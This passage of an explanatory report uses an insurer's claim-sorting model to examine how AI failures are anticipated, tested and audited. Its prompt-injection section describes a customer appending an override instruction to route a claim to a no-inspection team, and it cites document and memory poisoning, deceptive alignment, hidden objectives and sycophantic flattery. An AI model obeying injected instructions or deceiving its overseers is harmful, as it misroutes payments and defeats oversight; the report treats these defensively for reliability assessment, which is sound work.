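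An FMEA also needs parts with separate functions, but no single weight in the model has the function of recognising burst pipes. Each weight contributes to many answers, and the effect of changing it depends on the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample FMEA row that avoids this problem by listing as the component the model's alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as people intend. The failure is "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to have the intended goals. The paper rates its severity as catastrophic and its probability as "low but non-zero". Such a row may remind a team to consider the danger, but it does not locate a fault in the model or give a probability precise enough to rank.

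Small changes in the input also make failures hard to list. A payment program normally handles £20 and £21 with the same lines of code, so a tester who tries one amount learns something about the other. But a language model that answers correctly for "a pipe burst under the sink" may still get "water is coming from under the sink" wrong. If 20 words in a claim could each be swapped for one near-synonym, the claim has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions. Running them all would cost the insurer more than £5,000 for that one claim.

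A fault tree for misrouted claims has the same gap. A claim might go to the wrong team because the gateway garbles it, the list of teams is out of date, or the model picks the wrong team. Engineers could trace a garbled claim to a line of code and an old list to a missed update. The branch for the model would end with a measured error rate of 2% and no causes beneath it. If garbling and old lists together misrouted another 0.11% of claims, the tree would show underlying causes for only about 5% of all misrouted claims.

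### Data that fit more than one model

Some failures are hard to foresee because the training data do not settle what the model should learn. Suppose that, in the insurer's past claims, every claim that mentioned water came through the home-insurance page of its website, and no other claim did. A very simple sorter might calculate

property score = a × (claim mentions water) + b × (claim came from the home page)

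where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The brackets always match in the past data, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same scores. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 would pass exactly the same tests as one with a = 0 and b = 1. If the insurer then launched a phone app, a water claim sent through it would score 1 on the former model and 0 on the latter.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on data like the training data. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test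 images, and chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. Two of the models estimated the probability of disease about equally well on images from the familiar cameras, but differed markedly on images from the new one. A list of one model's failures would therefore have been an unreliable guide to the other's.

The problem also affected larger models. D'Amour and colleagues retrained two image classifiers many times with different random numbers. On ordinary photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points for both. On photographs with distorted contrast, it rose to 0.8 points for the smaller classifier and 1.9 for the larger, although the larger was far more accurate on average. On pixelated photographs, the larger classifier's accuracy varied less than the smaller one's.

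In the insurer's example, the model that depends on the home page has learned a shortcut, a clue that works in the training data but not in some situations where the model will be used. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink in its training photographs, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was good evidence in those photographs, so adding more of the same kind would have strengthened the shortcut. The ink would have been missing, however, from a photograph of a patient no doctor had yet seen.

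Language models can also differ in the shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. The versions were about equally accurate, but they differed in how strongly they associated certain jobs with women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

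BERT is tiny compared with the models of 2026, so these figures cannot show how large the effect is in a current model. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues still included shortcut learning and sensitivity to rewording among the failures an AI system may have, but they did not measure how common either is. The insurer can test only for shortcuts it suspects, for example by changing the web page recorded on past claims and checking whether the model's answers change. A new version of the model may also have learned different shortcuts.

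### Claims that contain instructions

In a prompt injection attack, a model treats text in its data as an instruction. A customer might end a claim by telling the sorter to ignore its other instructions and choose the team that pays small claims without an inspection. Conventional programs had a similar weakness when they pasted customers' text into database commands, but programmers can prevent it by sending the commands and the data separately. A language model receives the insurer's prompt and the customer's claim as one sequence of text. Training can make the model more likely to follow the prompt rather than instructions in the claim, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

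The attacker may not need to write to the model directly. Pan and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2025), who attacked a model through documents it retrieves, and Dong and colleagues (2025), who corrupted an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. These studies show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed against a service like the insurer's.

An FMEA can include a row for prompt injection, but the probability score would mean little. Disks of one type may fail at a fairly steady rate, but a customer who finds wording that works can use it in every claim and share it with others. The insurer can score the effect more confidently because it depends on the sorter's permissions. An injected instruction could put a claim in the wrong queue, but the sorter cannot pay it.

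### An FMEA for AI systems

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to these difficulties. They look for failures at four levels, and a serious incident may involve several levels. The insurer's sorter mainly raises problems at the technical level, but the other levels would matter if the insurer replaced it with agents that could act on claims.

| Level | Possible failure at the insurer | Suitable controls |
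|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model sends a flood claim to the motor team | Validation and drift monitoring |
| Operational loop | An agent keeps resending a claim after an error | Checks between steps, and escalation to a person |
| Agentic conduct | An agent pays a claim that it had authority only to queue | Minimal permissions and an independent gate on actions |
| Network and governance | Several agents using the same model approve the same bad claim | Independent verification |

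The levels are useful because a system can fail even when none of its parts has obviously failed. In Pan and colleagues' example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A team that examined each part separately might miss this, so the method also covers the connections between parts and people.

Their summary table lists the typical causes, warning signs and controls for 12 kinds of failure. One is brittleness, in which a small change in the input causes a large change in the result. Its causes include reliance on superficial clues, and the warning sign is a big change in performance when testers reword the input or make a tool fail. The suggested controls include strict formats and a safe fallback mode. The table has no columns for effects or severity, which depend on the service, so the insurer would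 have to add them.

Pan and colleagues also reinterpret several terms from reliability engineering. Stress testing a machine might involve heat or vibration, while stress testing an AI system can involve reworded requests or malicious documents. A repair may mean retraining the system or narrowing its permissions. Exposure, the amount of use during which failures could occur, may be measured in tasks or tool calls. Their analysis of self-driving test cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019 shows why exposure matters. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times higher.

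The definition of failure also changes. Pan and colleagues count a right answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The insurer would need to limit these referrals, because a sorter that referred every claim would have no failures by this measure but would leave staff to sort 10,000 claims a day by hand.

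The method mainly organises failures that people already know about. Its 12 rows describe broad kinds of failure, so the insurer can know that a model may be brittle without knowing which claims will expose this. A team is more likely to discover new failures through the stress tests and incident reports that Pan and colleagues recommend alongside the table, though the table can help the team choose where to test. The paper's three case studies demonstrate statistical methods on cars, an image classifier and simulated perception software. None tests whether the AI version of FMEA finds failures that a team would otherwise miss.

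Ordinary FMEA has a mixed record of anticipating failures. Two English hospital teams used it to list possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared their lists with 22 relevant incidents reported over three years. The teams had anticipated the types of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, an ordinary failure that neither team had listed, although it was the most commonly reported. The sample was small, and staff do not report every incident.

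Using incident reports to update the list of failure modes seems to help. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a trial of more than 15 months in which analysts added 16 failure modes to their lists in response to incident reports. The insurer could do the same with misrouted claims. But an entry such as "the sorter misroutes claims about leaking washing machines" may go out of date when the provider changes the model.

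### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Much of the software around a model can still be analysed conventionally, as an outage at the internet traffic company Cloudflare illustrates. The outage, on 18 November 2025, affected OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage November 18 2025* (2025). It began with a machine-learning model that estimates whether each website request comes from a bot.

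Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that lists the features of a request the model should consider. An automatic process replaces this file every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that loaded it could accept at most 200. A change to database permissions that morning made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have turned away genuine visitors.

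Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database initially had the new permissions, so the process sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. After about three hours, the engineers restored an earlier file, and most traffic returned to normal.

An FMEA could have included "the feature file exceeds its limit" without anyone understanding how the model recognises bots. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing similar outages, identifies two places where better error handling would probably have spared most customers. The program that read the file could have used safe default values, and the traffic software could have let requests through when the bot detector failed. By spring 2026, according to a later update on the plan, Cloudflare had reviewed how its critical products could fail.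 If the software cannot read a new file, it now keeps the last good one, or lets traffic through if it has none. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually.

A failure mode missing from the list is easier to see after the outage than before it. Cloudflare's engineers had set the limit themselves, but their code still assumed that the file would be valid. A file of the right size with slightly wrong contents could still pass the new safeguards, load normally and make the bot scores less accurate.

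The insurer could review its own software in the same way. If the list of teams arrives empty, the gateway can keep using yesterday's list, and if the model returns a code that is not on the list, the gateway can send the claim to a person. Neither check would stop a burst-pipe claim from going to the motor team, because the motor team's code is valid.

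## How much testing would show that a model is dependable?

Even if nobody can list the ways a model might fail, the insurer can run it on many claims and count the failures. A few hundred claims are enough to measure a common error such as misrouting, but showing that a serious failure almost never happens takes far more.

Suppose the insurer plans to replace its sorter with an agent that also pays small claims. A misrouted claim causes a delay, but the insurer may never recover money paid to the wrong person. At 10,000 claims a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean one wrong payment a day, and a rate of one in a million would mean three or four a year.

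### The rule of three

The best possible test result is no wrong payments at all. If the agent makes a wrong payment on a fraction p of claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that it gets through n claims without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject, called the 95% upper limit, satisfies

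(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is below about 3%.

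The insurer can use the rule to calculate how many claims it needs to test. The table assumes that each claim costs half a penny to run and takes five minutes to check.

| Rate of wrong payments to rule out | Claims with no wrong payment | Cost of running the model | Staff time for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | £1.50 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | £150 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | £15,000 | 250,000 hours |

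The last figure is a year's work for about 150 people. A test that allows one wrong payment must be longer, because the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would then take 47,000 claims.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is one in 30,000, a third of the target of one in 10,000, it has only a 37% chance of processing 30,000 claims without a wrong payment. For a 95% chance, its true error rate would have to be about one in 600,000.

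Planners should not add these limits together. Suppose the agent handles 30,000 claims with none of ten kinds of failure. The limit for each kind is one in 10,000, so the ten add up to one in 1,000. But the limit for all ten together is still one in 10,000, because none of them occurred in those 30,000 claims. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule partly because its pessimistic estimates add up when people combine risks in this way.

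### Why testing alone falls short

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep going. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the program's failure rate, they found that after t₀ hours without a failure

chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. An often-quoted requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of lasting that long, a program would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

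Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for one failure among 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement did not avoid the problem. For one program, this method implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

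An insurer's model does not need to be as dependable as an airliner, and the insurer can test it on thousands of claims at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that a system that receives inputs infrequently could be tested much faster than it would run in service. But they noted that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Checking test results has become the main obstacle as computing has become cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about the software that runs a test and the method of judging its results. If the insurer's checkers miss half of the wrong payments, it needs twice as many claims with no detected error to support the same upper limit on the error rate. A second language model could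 check payments faster than people, but it might make the same errors as the agent.

The 2011 article also corrected the common misreading that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The two replied that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Evidence besides testing

All of this applies to ordinary software too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But engineers of conventional software can add other evidence by reviewing the code, keeping the design simple, proving that it has certain properties, or changing a trusted program only a little at a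 time.

Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics shows how such evidence can count. In a simple version of their model, an observer's earlier confidence works like b extra hours of running without failure:

chance of another t hours without a failure = (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

The same formula works with claims in place of hours. If a design review gave as much evidence as 20,000 claims handled without a failure, the review plus a failure-free test of 10,000 claims would give as much confidence as a failure-free test of 30,000 with no review. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that earlier information is especially valuable when nobody has seen a failure, and that analysts should use all of it instead of assuming they know nothing.

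It is hard to justify a value for b. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n previous projects. With no other knowledge of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets.

A language model offers less of this evidence, because reviewers cannot confirm from its weights that it will never pay the wrong person. The provider may cite millions of successful requests from other customers, but few of those customers will have used it to pay insurance claims. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even for conventional software there was no convincing measure of how similar two products are. The insurer therefore has to rely more on its own tests.

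The insurer can reduce the testing it needs by putting an ordinary program between the agent and the bank. The program might refuse any payment that is above £500 or goes to an account that does not match the policy. If the program blocked 99% of wrong payments and the agent attempted one on one in 10,000 claims, a wrong payment would get through on only one claim in a million. By the rule of three, the insurer could support the 99% figure if the program blocked all of about 300 realistic wrong payments in a test. Testing the agent and the program would then take about 30,300 cases, compared with 3 million for the agent alone.

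Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of separation, in which a small, simple subsystem handles the dangerous cases. They cited British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not let planners assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any greater safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

### When test results stop applying

The rule of three assumes that test claims resemble the claims the agent will later handle. Suppose the agent pays all 30,000 test claims correctly, but only 300 of them concern floods. The upper limit on the error rate for flood claims is then 3/300, or 1%. If a storm raises floods to 30% of all claims, the test no longer rules out an overall error rate of about 0.3%, which is 30 times the original limit. Testing more claims of other kinds would barely help, because the test would still include only 300 flood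 claims.

For the same reason, a provider's test results do not necessarily apply to a customer's use of the system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another.

The calculation is even less reliable against attackers, because they choose their inputs. Random testing will probably miss the one wording in a million that makes the agent pay a false claim, but fraudsters will look for it. The insurer can hire people to attack the agent before launch. If they find no weakness, that would be reassuring, but the insurer could not use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from it, because their attempts are not a random sample of what fraudsters will try.

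Test evidence also goes out of date when a system changes. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the intended operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. When a model, prompt, tool or collection of documents changes, they advise retesting whatever the change affects, but this is hard to identify in a language model. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed weeks of testing in 2026 before a broader evaluation showed a decline.

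If the insurer repeated its 30,000-claim test for each of four new versions a year, the checking would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Evidence from actual use would take less work to gather. The agent would handle 3 million claims in 300 days, and if nobody found a wrong payment, the insurer could report a rate of wrong payments below one in a million. However, this would work only if staff could recognise every wrong payment and the provider left the model unchanged for most of a year.

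Ordinary software has the same problem in a milder form. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the harm a bad repair might do has no upper limit. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards without a related failure.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model may fail a test it passed the day before, even if nobody has changed the model, whereas a conventional program will usually pass the same test again.

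The same request can produce different answers, mainly because the software that picks each token usually does so partly at random, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should in theory always produce the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, a model often doesn't give the same answer each time it receives the same request. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other eight saying "New York City".

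The cause lies in how computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first sum it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, while in the second it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which is more probable, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

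The order changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The most efficient way to divide the additions among a chip's processors depends on the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The insurer's answer can therefore vary with how many other customers are using the model at that moment. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, but He found that this plays no part in the usual calculations for generating text.

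He rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models. An insurer that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model depends on its provider to offer the option.

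The problem would rarely affect the claims sorter, because its answer is a short code and one team is usually much more likely than the others. An agent that reasons at length before paying a claim gives small differences more chance to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem was especially pronounced in reasoning models, and that the number and type of chips could change the answers.

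The rule of three still holds if the agent's answers vary, provided that each trial is a new claim chosen at random. But a single trial is then weak evidence of how the agent will handle that particular claim again. Making the model's answers repeatable would help staff reproduce a fault, though the agent could then give the same wrong answer every time.

### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts sounds fairly dependable. But if each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

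0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%

If a job has eight steps that all have to go right, each step would have to succeed 98.7% of the time for the whole job to succeed 90% of the time.

An agent's average success rate alone does not show how often it will succeed at the same task eight times out of eight. One agent might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so it would succeed in all eight attempts on 90% of tasks. Another might have a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and would succeed in all eight on only 43% of tasks. The insurer would probably prefer the first agent, because testing could identify the kinds of claim it gets wrong, and staff could handle those.

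### Reliability and capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences separately from accuracy. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined 12 metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
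| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changes in data format, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, a score combining both |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm results? | Compliance, severity of violations |

This use of "reliability" is broader than the usual engineering one, since it includes robustness and the severity of failures. For the consistency of outcomes on a task with success rate p, they used

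consistency = (2p − 1)²

and averaged the result over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent that always succeeds on nine tenths of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1. The agent with a 90% chance on every task would score 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, had 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulated an airline's customer service. The agents attempted every task five times. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2.

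Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might produce different results.

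Newer models' stated confidence did match their success rates more closely, and the newest broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to what the insurer fears. On GAIA, however, models had become little better at identifying their own wrong answers, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that cannot do this will not reliably pass the right claims to a person.

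The overall score may understate the progress because most models already scored close to the maximum for handling tool faults and changes in data format, so these metrics had little room to rise. The researchers acknowledge that their choice and weighting of metrics were partly subjective. They also tried only one way of building an agent for each benchmark.

The study is better at comparing models than at measuring rare failures. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26, with five attempts at each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if an agent caused no serious harm in any run, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 2.3% on the rate of serious harm, or 230 claims a day at the insurer. The true limit would be higher, because five attempts at one task provide less evidence than attempts at five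 independent tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that a good average could not hide rare but severe failures.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Testers can learn about rare conditions faster by creating them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, so engineers introduce them deliberately and observe the effects. When IT departments do this to services in use, they call it chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that caused failures in the company's systems to check that the service survived.

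Researchers now do something similar to the tools that agents use. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and tools that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The program could delay a tool's reply, replace it with an error message or alter its contents. The researchers classified 57,240 discussions from public software projects to choose a realistic mix of faults.

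They ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models and three kinds of agent software, totalling 1,350 runs with and without faults. Faults reduced the average score for task completion from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, a fall of 60%. Yet the agents finished between 88% and 97% of the runs, depending on the model and software, so a monitoring tool that checked only whether runs finished would have missed most of the damage.

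A model with 120 billion weights did not keep a larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest difference. Both models came from the same family, so the result may not hold for other families.

Part of the fall was unavoidable, because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and an agent can't look up a policy when the only tool for doing so is broken. Permanent faults are probably overrepresented in public bug reports, because people report problems that keep happening. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with faults, but the faults in their study affected individual tool calls at random, so a second attempt would often have worked.

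Wrong data seems to cause more trouble than reported errors. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents 400 tasks and made a tool return either an error or a plausible but wrong answer. The fault occurred once or persisted. If no other tool could do the job, stopping properly counted as success. They also tried a prompt that warned the models about possible failures.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
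|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| One error message | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Persistent errors | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong data once | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Persistent wrong data | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The warning helped a great deal and had almost no drawbacks, but even warned agents failed most of the tasks with wrong data. *AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment. Its five agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly and just under half of those in which it returned bad data.

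Unlike chaos testing, these experiments require testers to check whether the agent did its task correctly. When Netflix switched off a server, ordinary monitoring could show whether customers were still able to watch films. If the insurer's policy database gives the agent another customer's record, the agent may still finish quickly and report success, so somebody has to check whether it paid the right person. The insurer would also be wise to run such tests on a copy of its payment system, since it could not easily reverse a real payment.

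Conventional safeguards can work well against some of these faults. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's software around the moment it changed an outside record. After a crash, the software may not know whether the change happened, and retrying may make the change twice. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler set-ups repeated the action 117 times. A fuller set-up never repeated it. This one gave every action a unique number, recorded it before acting, and checked the outside system after a crash.

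None of these safeguards required understanding how the model works. But the fuller set-up handled only about a seventh as many actions as the simplest one in the same time. It had no failures in testing, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on its likely failure rate at 1.5%. The true limit is higher because the tests reused model responses to just 24 cases.

Fault injection can make rare failures much cheaper to study. Suppose the policy database returns the wrong record for one claim in 10,000. A test of 30,000 ordinary claims would include only about three such errors. If the insurer instead injects the error into 300 claims and the agent makes a wrong payment on 150 of them, then

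rate of wrong payments from this cause = 1/10,000 × 150/300 = 1 in 20,000

The insurer would still need to know how often the database makes this error, and the result covers only a fault that somebody thought to inject.

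## Does looking inside a model help to assess its resilience?

Tests reveal only the faults that their cases trigger, and looking inside a model could in principle reveal others. The two simple sorters described earlier passed the same tests, although one depended on the word "water" and the other on the home-insurance page. Anyone who read their two weights could have told them apart before the insurer launched its phone app. A language model has billions of weights, so reading them is much harder, and how much it helps depends on what the assessor wants to know.

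### What each level of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests an outside auditor can run with each kind of access. Applied to the claims sorter, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| What the assessor can see | What this adds | Possible use for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test sets, and attacks written by hand or borrowed from other models | Count misrouted claims |
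| Probabilities of tokens | Attacks guided by changes in the probabilities | Find claims on which two teams were almost tied |
| Weights, and the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Attacks calculated from the weights, interpretability methods, and further training | Look for signs that the model depends on the web page |
| Training and deployment records | Checks on the data, the methods and the provider's own tests | Learn that flood claims were rare in the training data |

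One argument for looking inside a model is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot show that there are none. An auditor who has the weights can also search for failures more efficiently, because software can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the answer, then follow the most damaging change instead of guessing. This works best on images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Auditors without the weights can get some of this benefit by running the search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one, a method that produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

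Internal access might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal numbers, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to match. This would be stronger evidence than any number of test conversations, although the classifiers might just have been too weak to find the information.

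Providers worry that auditors will leak the weights of their models. The paper suggests letting auditors run their methods remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the provider's offices, as nuclear inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum. These audits measure how the system behaves, and they work on any kind of model. The insurer mainly needs to know how many claims go to the wrong team, and measuring outputs is the right way to find out.

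The insurer can also see more than an ordinary black-box auditor. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical business customer as a "grey-box" investigator, who has logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but no weights or training data. These records would reveal an out-of-date list of teams. Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 also lay mostly in the software and settings around the model, but Anthropic, as the provider, held the relevant records.

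### Experiments with different access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could access.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors. This is unsurprising, because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs. The sorter's error rate is also defined by its outputs, so the insurer would probably gain more from extra test claims than from seeing the weights.

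Internal access mattered more in another task, where the outputs could be misleading because a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by AUROC, here the chance that an auditor rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Auditors that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, while seeing the last internal layer added 0.06 and seeing the first added 0.05.

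The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. An auditor trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internal layers scored 0.90. With access to the layer closest to the output, an auditor scored 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after training on 3,000. But the auditors did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. This seriously limits their use in assessing resilience, because an assessor usually wants to find failures that nobody has collected examples of.

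Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested what an auditor could find by only sending inputs to a model and reading its predictions. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one large flaw in each of 24 copies, such as an underestimated risk for one group of patients. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described small effects that did exist in the model, but 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing in it. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result does not show how well the method finds unexpected kinds of flaw.

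Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights for two of the unflawed models. With the weights, its description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the model's predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang (2026) had earlier found a similar result with simulated patients, in *Computation, not weight access*. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well with or without access to the weights. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it became unreliable once the networks reached 3,457 weights.

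These networks had at most 25 inputs, so an auditor could explore their behaviour fairly thoroughly. Nobody can test a language model on every possible insurance claim, so internal access may be worth more there. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data uncovered it, but the team with only API access did not.

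### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is one of the main tools for interpreting language models. As a model processes a claim, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One activation usually helps represent many concepts, so analysts learn little by reading activations individually. The autoencoder is a separate, small network meant to rewrite the list in terms of a few recognisable features.

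*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, gives the calculation. If h is the list of activations,

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂)

a = the K largest values in z, with the others set to zero

ĥ = W₂a + b₁

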